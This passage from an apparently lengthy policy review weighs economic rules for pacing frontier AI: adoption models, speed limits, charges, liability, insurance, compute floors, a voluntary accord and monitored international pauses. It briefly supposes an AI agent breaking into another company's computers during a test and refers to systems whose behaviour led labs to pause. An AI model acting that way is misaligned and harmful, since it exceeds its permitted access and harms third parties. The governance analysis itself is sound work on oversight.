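This happens because a more capable technology also does more damage. People in the example discount the future at 4 percent a year. At that rate, the present value of irreversible damage is about 71 times the first year's damage if the damage grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. A short delay also gives up a smaller fraction of the benefits, because a larger share of them lies far in the future.

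The result depends on the assumption that damage grows in proportion to capability and exceeds the benefits once a disaster happens. In the early years, faster growth can still speed up adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse, and that the numbers in their model are very uncertain. Their planner controls how widely people use a technology, not how quickly companies improve it, so the 40 and 60 years are not estimates of how long to slow capability research.

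### When people learn only by using it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption about learning, that some harms appear only when many people use a product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone has it. A planner would then learn nothing by waiting, and might want people to adopt AI sooner to find out whether it is harmful.

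His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that takes place. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. A planner who can't learn anything should allow AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below one in three. The table shows the best level of use in the first period when that chance is just below the limit and when it is just above. In the cases where a planner can learn by waiting, waiting has a 50 percent chance of revealing the harm if it is real.

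| How people learn | Can they stop using AI later? | Best first use if the chance of harm is 30% (% of full use) | If it is 35% (% of full use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100 | 0 |
| By using AI | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| By using AI | No | 59 | 46 |
| By waiting | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| By waiting | No | 0 | 0 |

If people learn by using AI and can stop later, even a fairly pessimistic planner should allow full use, because the information is worth the risk of one bad period. With these numbers, this holds up to a 49 percent chance of harm. (One formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a sign error that would put the limit at 90 percent.) If people can't stop later, the optimistic planner limits use, but the pessimistic one still allows some in order to learn. If people learn by waiting and can't stop once they start, both planners should wait.

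Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. Learning from use makes much less sense for an irreversible loss of control, because people could no longer respond after the event that proved the danger. Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could still provide a warning.

A planner could encourage wide use of existing AI models, where mistakes are mostly reversible, while slowing the development of stronger ones, where some may be irreversible. People would learn about job losses and misinformation from wide use, but they might learn little about dangers that only stronger models pose.

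### A speed limit for companies that know more

Companies usually know more about their own models than a regulator does, and they may not share that knowledge. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works whether a firm learns by waiting or by advancing the technology, and however eager it is to go ahead. They propose that the regulator cap how far the technology may advance by each date, and adjust the cap as it learns more. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and chooses its own pace.

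The regulator sets the cap at the point to which it would take the technology itself, given what it knows. If the firm reaches the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it has either found bad news or is holding back in case bad news arrives. The model assumes the firm worries less about harm than society does, so society would want at least as much caution. The result is therefore never worse, on average, than the regulator's own plan. No rule can guarantee more than that, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

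A tax gives weaker protection. Suppose the next advance is worth 10 to the firm and 10 to society if the technology is safe, but costs the firm 10 and society 100 if it is dangerous. Society should want the advance only if the chance of danger is below 9 percent. A firm that pays a tax of 5 will go ahead at any chance below 25 percent, including when its private research puts the chance at 20 percent. A higher tax could stop it, but to set that tax the regulator would need to know how the firm values success and failure.

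In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo call this problem weak optimism. The firm stays just confident enough to continue, when society would want it to be more confident first. They show that without a hard limit, the resulting losses can be arbitrarily large. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later without being forced to. The result also holds if the technology becomes safer over time, for example through safety research.

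The speed limit protects against the regulator not knowing what a firm will learn or what the firm wants. It doesn't protect against the regulator's ignorance about AI, because the regulator sets the limit using its own beliefs. A regulator that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.38 percent would set a much higher limit than one that puts it at 75 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should decide.

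They also wrote, at the start of June 2026, that the widely signed 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and companies had learned a great deal by building them. The attack on Hugging Face came the following month. An attack like that should lead a regulator to lower an adjustable cap, though it doesn't prove that the 2023 letter was right.

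### Telling safety research from capability research

A planner who wants less capability research and more safety research must be able to tell the two apart. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) warns that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and argues that researchers should aim to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. One of its examples of safety research is anomaly detection, which helps operators notice when a model behaves strangely or encounters an unfamiliar situation. The same method could also make a model more reliable at ordinary work, including AI research.

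The takeoff scenario shows roughly how much such a side effect matters. Suppose a safety method lowers every later hazard by 10 percent but also brings stronger models forward by a month. Safety researchers lose a month in which they would have lowered those hazards by about 8 percent, so the method's net benefit is less than 2 percent. If it brings stronger models forward by two months, it raises later hazards by about 7 percent overall. Someone who judged the method only by how well it worked on today's models would miss this.

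Gan considers a version of the scenario in which a fifth of the compute that labs use for safety research also advances capability as a side effect. A year's pause, with the freed compute moved to safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 percentage points in this version, instead of 55. Fixed limits on each use of compute still lower it by 59 points, provided the regulator knows about the side effect and tightens the limits to keep the delay at a year. A hazard ceiling adjusted to cause a year's delay lowers the probability by only 10.5 points without the side effect, and raises the probability by 24 points when the side effect is present.

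If a rule limited capability research but not safety research, companies would also have a reason to label any project with both effects as safety research. Gan notes that it is easier to distinguish training a model from serving customers than to distinguish safety research from capability research. A limit on all research and training would therefore be easier to check, but it would also restrict the safety work that makes a slower pace worthwhile.

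### Which decisions survive ignorance

A planner that can't measure safety productivity can look for policies that help across a wide range of its possible values. Gan compares several rules in ten versions of the takeoff scenario, each with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The table shows how many percentage points each of four rules takes off that probability in five of those versions. A minus sign means the rule makes a catastrophe more likely. The fixed shares limit capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and reserve 25 percent for safety. The maximum delay is 12 months under every rule except extra safety research at customers' expense, which causes no delay.

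| Safety research | Fixed shares | Pause with safety research | Hazard ceiling | Extra safety research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as fitted | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 |
| Half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 | 14.9 |
| A quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | 7.4 |
| Three times as productive by the end | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 35.9 |
| Half of knowledge lost by the end | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 | 21.3 |

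Moving compute into safety research early helps in every case, though by very different amounts. The hazard ceiling does not always help, because it slows labs mainly near the end of the run. If safety research is weak, labs then have to wait a long time with very dangerous models before they know enough to continue. With the original ceiling of 0.0492 and safety research productivity at a quarter of its fitted value, labs would fall 52 months behind and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 95 percent.

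Fixed shares can fail too, because the slower pace they impose adds risk if safety research is almost useless. When the productivity of safety research is unknown, the most robust choice is to do more of it by reducing services to customers. If the research teaches nothing, the risk stays the same and customers lose only those services.

Gan also tests giving 8 percent of compute to capability research, 50 percent to safety research and 42 percent to customers. This split lowers the probability of catastrophe in all ten versions and never delays a level of capability by more than 11.5 months. Customers lose up to 5.2 percent of services over five years and 45 percent over two. But all ten versions assume the same high risk at full speed, so the test can't show that the protection is worth the delay and lost services. A planner who accepts the surveys' risk estimate of 5 to 10 percent could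 reasonably choose a smaller shift towards safety research, and one who accepts the forecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent might choose no delay.

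## What a planner could do

Developers go too fast, or do too little safety research, for several separate reasons, and a tool that addresses one may not address the others. The table shows which reason each tool addresses and what a planner has to observe to use it.

| Tool | Fault it corrects | What the planner must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on capability research | Companies ignore the harm they do to others | How much capability research each company does |
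| Limit on capability research | The same, and the race to be first | The same |
| Payment for safety research | Companies ignore the safety they give to others | Which work makes AI safer |
| Liability | Companies ignore the harm they do to others | Who caused the harm, once it has happened |
| Compulsory insurance | Companies can't pay for all the harm they cause | Whether insurers could really pay |
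| Testing before release | Companies misjudge the danger | What the tests found |
| Publishing capability findings | The race to be first, and harm to others | Whether anyone keeps findings back |

### A charge on capability research

The textbook remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm a decision-maker ignores minus any benefit it ignores. It is named after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it about a century ago. In the three-lab example, each unit of effort does an expected 7 of harm to others and brings the public a benefit of 3, so the right charge is 4 a unit. A lab then adds effort until its gain from another unit, 10 − *x*, equals its own expected loss of 1 plus the charge of 4. This happens at 5 units, which is the amount the planner would choose.

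The charge takes 20 from each lab, so the labs would oppose it. If the planner returns the money, each lab's payoff is 22.5, the same as when the labs chose for themselves, and the public is 24 better off. But the refund must not depend on current effort. If each lab got back a third of everything collected, it would recover a third of its own payment, so the effective charge would be only 2.67 and labs would choose 6.3 units.

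The charge should be higher when labs compete to be first. With the prize of 45, one more unit still adds 2 to a lab's expected prize when all three labs do 5 units, so the right charge is 6. The planner therefore has to estimate the harm, the benefit and the strength of the competition, and then measure the effort. It also has to charge the right companies, because a charge on the wrong industry raised the risk in Pinter's example.

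Measuring effort on capability research may be the hardest part. A tax inspector can count chips, but developers use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and test them for safety. A tax on all chips would discourage safety research too.

For safety research, the planner would pay labs instead of charging them. The safety method described earlier costs 4 to discover and is worth 8 in total, but the lab that discovers it counts only 1 of that, so any payment above 3 would get the work done. A grant requires the planner to judge in advance which projects will succeed. A prize for a finished method avoids this, but the lab has to bear the cost of failed attempts.

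### A price or a limit

The planner could also limit each lab to 5 units. If it knew everything, the charge and the limit would have the same effect. In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman compared them when companies know things about their own costs that the planner doesn't. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarises his finding that a limit is better when companies' marginal costs are fairly flat, because a slightly wrong charge then changes their behaviour a lot.

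Suppose the first units of effort are worth either 8 or 12 each to a lab, instead of 10, and only the labs know which. A charge of 4 leads each lab to choose 3 units in the first case and 7 in the second. Both choices are optimal because every unit does the same harm. A limit of 5 is 2 units too high in the first case and 2 too low in the second, and loses 6 in total value either way.

The limit becomes better than the charge if the harm rises steeply. Suppose the net harm to others from a further unit is still 4 when each lab does 5 units, but rises by 3 for each unit that every lab adds and falls by 3 for each unit that every lab cuts. The best choices are now 4.5 and 5.5 units. Compared with these, the limit of 5 loses 1.5, while the charge still leads labs to choose 3 or 7 and loses 13.5. In general, the limit does better when the harm from an extra unit changes faster than the unit's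 value to the lab.

Irreversibility matters because it rules out trial and error. A planner that sets a charge on sugary drinks too low can raise it next year, but it may get no second try after a loss of control. Irreversibility alone doesn't call for a limit, though, since the catastrophe in the first case is also irreversible and the charge works perfectly there. If each unit adds the same small chance of catastrophe, a small error in effort means a small error in risk.

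The case for a limit is therefore strongest where the danger rises steeply from an unknown point. The takeoff scenario is such a case, because most of its danger comes in the last three months. A planner could also use both tools, charging for capability research up to a limit and allowing none beyond it.

### Making compute dearer

A government that can't see how companies use compute might still be able to change its price, for instance with a tax on chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when this makes AI safer. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a prize, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all.

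If a developer uses *X*ₚ of its compute for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

where *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *β* and *α* measure how fast performance and safety grow with compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. The odds against a developer causing a disaster are *s* to 1, so *s* = 4 means an 80 percent chance that it causes none.

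When all developers are alike, making compute more expensive raises safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Jensen and his co-authors found this by solving the model numerically. It holds because higher prices make developers buy less compute for both purposes, which raises safety only if buying more for both would reduce it.

For example, suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so that *α*/*β* is 1. If *θ* is 2, doubling both kinds of compute lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 74 percent, so making compute more expensive helps. If *θ* is 0.5, the same doubling raises the chance from 80 to 83 percent, so making compute more expensive does harm. Nobody has measured *θ* for the systems that matter most, but people who expect safety to get much harder as AI improves are in effect assuming it is high.

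Subsidizing compute for a single developer can also help or harm. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, so the developer can be very careful. A small subsidy may only narrow the gap between developers and lead them to take less care over safety. Jensen and colleagues find that even helping a developer that takes safety somewhat more seriously than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely, because the rivals take more risks to catch up.

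In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. He thinks giving discounts to developers that pass a safety audit is probably much better. That would reward the right behaviour directly, but the government would again need information from inside the companies.

### Liability, and developers who misjudge the risk

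Liability needs less information in advance, because a court measures the harm after it happens. Suppose each lab had to pay all 7,000 that others lose in a catastrophe it caused, and could afford to. Each lab would then count the full expected loss of 8 per unit and choose 2 units. That is too few, because the lab pays for harm to others but earns nothing from the public's benefit of 3. Total value would be 24, more than the 13.5 from the labs' own choices but less than the 37.5 from the right charge.

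The effect of liability also depends on what developers believe. If a lab thinks each unit is only a tenth as dangerous as it really is, the lab expects to pay only 0.7 per unit for harm to others. It would then choose 9.2 units, only slightly fewer than the 9.9 it would choose without liability.

An upfront charge based on the planner's estimate works much better here. With a charge of 4, the same lab would choose 5.9 units, close to the best level of 5. To reach 5, the planner would have to charge 4.9, because the lab also underestimates its own expected loss by 0.9. But the planner can't see what the lab believes. If the planner asks, the lab can claim to be as worried as everyone else and pay only 4.

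Guerreiro and colleagues show that both problems arise more generally. In their model, taxes on actual harm lead a developer to the best choice if it agrees with society about the risk, but not if it is more optimistic. Taxes on expected harm could work only if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs, and developers have a reason to feign pessimism. The tax would also have to correct how much the developer tests its product, because an optimist expects tests to go well and so is too willing to expose people to them.

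Guerreiro and his co-authors propose that the regulator control releases directly rather than rely on taxes. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release a product to everyone or must test it on a limited group. It then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. In the model, this reaches the social optimum even if no one else knows what the developer believes. Regulators already use similar trials for financial products and self-driving cars. Guerreiro and his co-authors also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which they say was partly meant to learn about the model's risks.

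The method, like learning from wide use, is better suited to reversible harms such as fraud and misinformation than to a loss of control, which the test itself could cause. The regulator also decides whether to approve a release after the company has built the model. The method, like a speed limit, depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability doesn't change the decision of a lab that would lose everything in a catastrophe anyway. Compulsory insurance could help, because the lab has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong. If an insurer could cover the full 7,000, estimated the risk correctly and could see the lab's effort, it would charge 7 a unit. The lab would face the same cost whether it was rich or nearly bankrupt. The insurer would also have its own reason to inspect the lab's safety work.

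But an insurer has limited assets too. If it could pay only 2,000, it would need to charge only 2 a unit, and labs would choose 7 units, the same as under an agreement that ignored the public. Insurers normally pay one customer's claim from many other customers' premiums. This works for house fires, but not for an event that ruins every customer, and perhaps the insurer, at once.

Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have already tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. If the law required insurance that no one would sell, it would amount to a ban. The government could sell the insurance itself, but the premium would in effect be a charge on capability research, and the government would still have to estimate the risk itself.

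A government could get around the limit set by a lab's assets by fining labs for smaller incidents. Suppose each unit of effort also leads to an average of 0.1 minor incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers during a test. A fine of 40 per incident would add the right average charge of 4 per unit of effort, and a lab with assets of 1,000 could easily pay it. An optimistic lab would also learn from frequent fines that it had misjudged the risk. But labs would have a reason to hide incidents, and the fine would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the same kind of work caused both minor incidents and catastrophes.

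Combining policy tools may work when a single tool does not. In an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor liability was enough by itself. Mandatory testing combined with liability reached the social optimum, even when developers had limited liability, provided that testing was cheap.

### Four limits from the AI Futures Project

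The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals in the week after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest proposal and move towards the last, using either the second or the third but not both.

| Option | Rule | What auditors must check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | Whether companies use any compute for training or research | Companies can prepare for later training, and staff can still make models cheaper to run |
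| Compute floors | At least 70 percent serves outside customers and 25 percent goes to published safety research | What companies use their compute for, and whether they train on customers' data | Researchers may avoid using the newest code, because publishing would reveal it |
| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether a model's activity counts as AI research | Companies could abuse any exception for safety research |
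| Risk ceiling | Each company's existential risk stays below a limit, such as 1 percent a month | Almost everything, with access like an employee's | Estimates are judgments, so companies can press assessors and governments can abuse the process |

Under the compute floors, auditors avoid the difficult judgment of whether a project is safety or capability research, because they only check that the company publishes it. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little damage if companies used it all for capability research, and raise it as auditors learned what to allow. It would also have the government measure capability directly and adjust the floors if progress was too fast.

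The floors leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. Under the formula in Gan's takeoff scenario, the run would then take about 33 months instead of 18. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would also advance capability, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In that case the run would take about 28 months, and with a quarter of compute in safety research, the scenario's probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 19 percent.

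The AI Futures Project nevertheless prefers a risk ceiling, if assessors are competent. It objects that fixed floors add most of the extra time early, whereas it would rather slow the most dangerous stage. But in Gan's comparison of rules, a ceiling raised the risk when safety research was weak. The ceiling did slightly better than fixed shares only if safety research became much more productive by the end, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects.

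Gan's comparison leaves out another advantage of a risk ceiling: it rewards a company for any change that makes its systems safer, such as switching to a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily, while a compute floor rewards only the use of compute. But even the example ceiling of 1 percent a month would be far looser than aviation standards. US rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours, as the AI Futures Project itself points out.

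The think tank IFP proposes making pacing conditional by specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous, with a threshold for each. If research crossed a threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Such a rule would impose little burden if the danger never appeared, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to oppose it. However, someone would have to notice in time that research had crossed a threshold.

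All these rules rely on auditors, and how a government pays them affects how well they work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators who choose whether to invest in good methods of detecting unsafe work. Companies see that choice and then decide how careful to be.

Paying regulators only when they catch someone may lead them to stop investing in detection. If good detection makes companies behave, regulators have nothing to catch and lose the money they spent. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government must therefore be able to discover some failures on its own, ideally before they cause a disaster.

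### Paying for safety or slowing capability

A government might prefer to require more safety research instead of slowing capability research. Gan tests this in the takeoff scenario by requiring all three racing labs to put a fixed share of compute into safety research, while letting them choose how much to put into capability research.

| Required safety share (%) | Capability share that racing labs choose (%) | Catastrophe if labs race (%) | Catastrophe under a common rule on capability research (%) |
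|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 53.6 | 4.1 |

Racing labs respond to safer conditions by speeding up capability research. Under the scenario's equations, a 25 percent safety share would lower the probability to about 46 percent if the labs kept capability research at 50 percent. Because they speed up, about a quarter of that reduction is lost.

This probably exaggerates how much real companies would speed up. With 75 percent of compute in capability research and 25 percent in safety research, the labs have no compute left to serve customers. Gan's model allows that because the labs in it don't take customers' payments into account, but a real company would soon run short of money.

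The figure of 4.1 percent also requires a long delay. The common rule has no limit on delay, and at the usual safety share it extends the run to 69 months. If a rule may delay the end by at most 12 months, cutting capability research alone leaves a 47 percent probability of catastrophe, not much better than the 53.6 percent from safety research alone, which causes no delay.

The two tools work far better together. If companies put 7.7 percent of compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety research, the run still ends 12 months late, but the probability is about 16 percent. In the scenario, the limit keeps companies from speeding up because safety has improved, and the safety research makes the extra months more useful.

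### Who should give up the compute

A planner can take compute for safety research from customers, who then get less service during the run, or from capability research, which makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan compares the two options by how much hazard each removes for the same loss of services. Slowing capability research also makes customers wait longer for the compute that becomes available to them when the run ends.

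The value of that released compute decides the answer. Under the 11.5 percent cap on lost services, customers should give up the compute if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the run. If they can use less than that, capability research should give up some too. Gan considers two cases:

- **Customers can use everything.** They get 95 percent of compute after the run, so a delay costs them a lot. For the same loss of services, taking compute from customers removes about a third more hazard than taking it from capability research.
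- **Customers can't use any more than before.** They stay at 45 percent, perhaps because chips installed for training are poorly suited to serving them. A delay then costs them little, and taking compute from capability research removes about a third more hazard.

The answer also depends on how much of its compute a company already uses for capability research. Above 64 percent, a small cut causes so little delay that capability research should give up some compute in either case. According to Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more would put Anthropic above the threshold if it all went to capability research, but it also covers free users, the company's own use and some safety work, so the true share may be below 64 percent. One estimate put OpenAI's share in 2025 at about half.

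How customers value extra service matters even more. Gan assumes that doubling the service raises its value by 41 percent, and calls this a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. If the figure were only 19 percent, the compute should come from capability research, whatever customers could use later. If it were 68 percent, the compute should come from customers even in the second case. A larger cap on lost services also favours taking compute from capability research, because customers lose more value with each further unit as their share shrinks.

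The answer doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threshold stays at 63.5 percent, and early safety research that draws on customers' share still roughly halves the risk, to 14 percent. The AI Futures Project's floors instead draw only on capability research. Compared with Gan's starting shares, they raise customers' share from 45 to 70 percent and safety research's from 5 to 25 percent.

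### Publishing every capability finding

Publishing capability findings could slow labs even without a speed limit. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so all labs always have equally advanced AI. No lab can then get ahead, so they no longer compete to be first.

Sharing also changes how each lab weighs the hazard. When three labs share everything, extra research by one lab advances all of them a third as far as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much hazard. Each lab therefore weighs speed against risk in the same proportion as the three would together, and slows to the same pace as under a common rule. If the contest disappeared but each lab kept its findings to itself, labs would still do more than five times as much capability research as they would with sharing.

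Real publication differs from this in three ways:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead. In the scenario, that raises its chance of beating two evenly matched rivals from 33 to about 44 percent.
- **Secrecy.** Labs can keep their most valuable findings private, which gives them a reason to hurry again.
- **Foreign rivals.** Competitors in other countries can use published findings too, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

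Publication may also help new companies join the race, and in Gan's model more racing labs mean more risk. Sharing also reduces the reward for useful research. If the public's benefits from AI are as large as those in the studies of past innovation, labs that had to publish every finding might do too little research even when the danger was low. The AI Futures Project's narrower rule, which requires publication only of work done on safety compute, avoids much of this problem, but the labs would still be racing.

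### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a separate team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor examines the company, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

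Gan concludes that it won't slow the race in his model, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits might persuade companies to do more safety research, but even with a 25 percent safety share, the probability of catastrophe for racing labs in the scenario would be 53.6 percent. A voluntary promise about speed wouldn't hold for long, since each lab would do better by breaking it. If only one lab kept such a promise and almost stopped its capability research, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. That would lower the probability of catastrophe to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

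This conclusion follows partly because the model treats audits only as a way to increase safety research. An audit might also reveal a problem that makes a board postpone an AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 after discovering what their systems had done. Gan acknowledges that the model does not address how well the accord's oversight will work.

The accord may be most useful as preparation. Compute floors, a lag on research models and a risk ceiling all need people inside the companies who know what to look for, and the accord could train them. But it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals and the public couldn't use them to check whether a company was holding back. The text suggests that Congress might later turn the four layers into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still let companies choose their own speed.

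## Several governments and imperfect governments

A single planner could slow every developer in the world, but a real government can bind only the companies it controls, and it mostly cares about its own citizens.

About one person in 24 lives in the United States, so a US government that counted only American lives would ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe that killed everyone, much as a lab ignores the harm to other labs and the public. It would still be more careful than the labs, because it would count the harm they do to each other and to the American public. But it would accept more risk than people everywhere would choose together, and it would spend too little on safety research, since foreigners get much of the benefit.

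Governments also compete to be first. They may have a better reason to hurry than labs do, because they worry that a rival with stronger AI could dominate them militarily, while labs worry about losing customers. A government can force a common rule on its own labs, but no authority can force one on the United States and China. The two countries would have to agree to a rule, and each would need a way to check that the other was following it.

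### Holding back alone

In the takeoff scenario, one lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Gan finds that its rivals may respond by slowing down or speeding up. When one lab drops back, each rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe but may also gain more from extra speed. With three labs, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing slightly if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. With four labs, the threshold is eight times that amount, and with two labs, the rival always slows a little.

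Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the scenario. It starts six months behind the leader and advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and *δ* the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up in

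ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

Diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, because the follower has less left to copy. A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from copying therefore needs about 12 months to close a six-month lead. The 12 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan works backward from it to infer the four-fifths share, which nobody has measured.

The leader can therefore pause for about a year before losing its lead. The next table shows the probability that either country causes a catastrophe when the leader adopts various policies and the follower keeps racing. The result depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, for instance by using its AI to defend against the other country's.

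| What the leader does | Catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes (%) | Catastrophe if each country's danger lasts until it finishes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 99 |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the compute to safety research | 29 | 94 |
| Puts 5 percent of compute into capability and 25 percent into safety | 41 | 86 |
| Takes 25 percent for safety from customers, without slowing down | 57 | 99 |
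| Caps its monthly risk | 97 | 99 |
| Does research only with older models | 87 | 97 |

Capping monthly risk and using older models both lower the risk from the leader's own AI, but they raise the world's risk. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the run, so the follower catches up and two very dangerous programmes run side by side. The common rule that was best for three labs also fails here, because it leaves the leader doing so little capability research that the follower overtakes it after about 14 months. The leader has to keep at least 0.85 percent of its compute in capability research to stay ahead until it finishes.

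The follower's own safety research matters a lot if the follower still poses a danger after the leader finishes. Suppose the leader puts 7.7 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 90 percent if the follower learns about safety at half the leader's usual rate, and 51 percent if it learns at the full rate. If it learns at half the rate but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the probability is 35 percent. Even a purely selfish government would therefore have good reason to give its safety methods to a rival. It would also want to guard its capability methods, because halving diffusion would let it pause about three months longer. Separating the two kinds of method would be as hard for a government as it is for a lab.

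### How long an agreement could hold

Both countries could pause capability research together and continue safety research. If the danger ends when one country finishes, a 12-month joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 percent. But each country would be tempted to restart in secret.

Gan represents this temptation with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, while the country left waiting gets 0.6. If the waiting country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts, and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

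"In time" means before the cheating country catches up, and that deadline becomes harder to meet as the pause goes on. Neither country's models improve during the pause, but both keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Detection rate needed (% a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
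|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, even though the leader's lead is the same as when the pause began. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. So inspectors have to count each country's chips as well as judge how advanced its models are, and they have to detect cheating faster each month.

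The date depends on the terms of the agreement and on how similar the two countries are.

| Change | Last month the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the period the model covers) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
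| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never worthwhile |

For comparison, Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or some other way to keep the window from shrinking so fast. The window shrinks only because compute grows, so a limit on installing new chips would be an obvious option, but inspectors would have to enforce that limit too.

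These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. At the lowest rate of monitoring that deters cheating, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. In the scenario, a follower that cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule. The timing therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a war.

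A very dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to enforce. If the payoffs reflected the scenario's own risks, 80 percent for racing and 2.3 percent for the joint pause, the leader would rather let its rival cheat than restart the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made racing less deadly. With these payoffs, the agreement would be worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

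Gan also counts only the financial cost of monitoring. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a stronger model may also learn how to attack the centre.

### The case for racing

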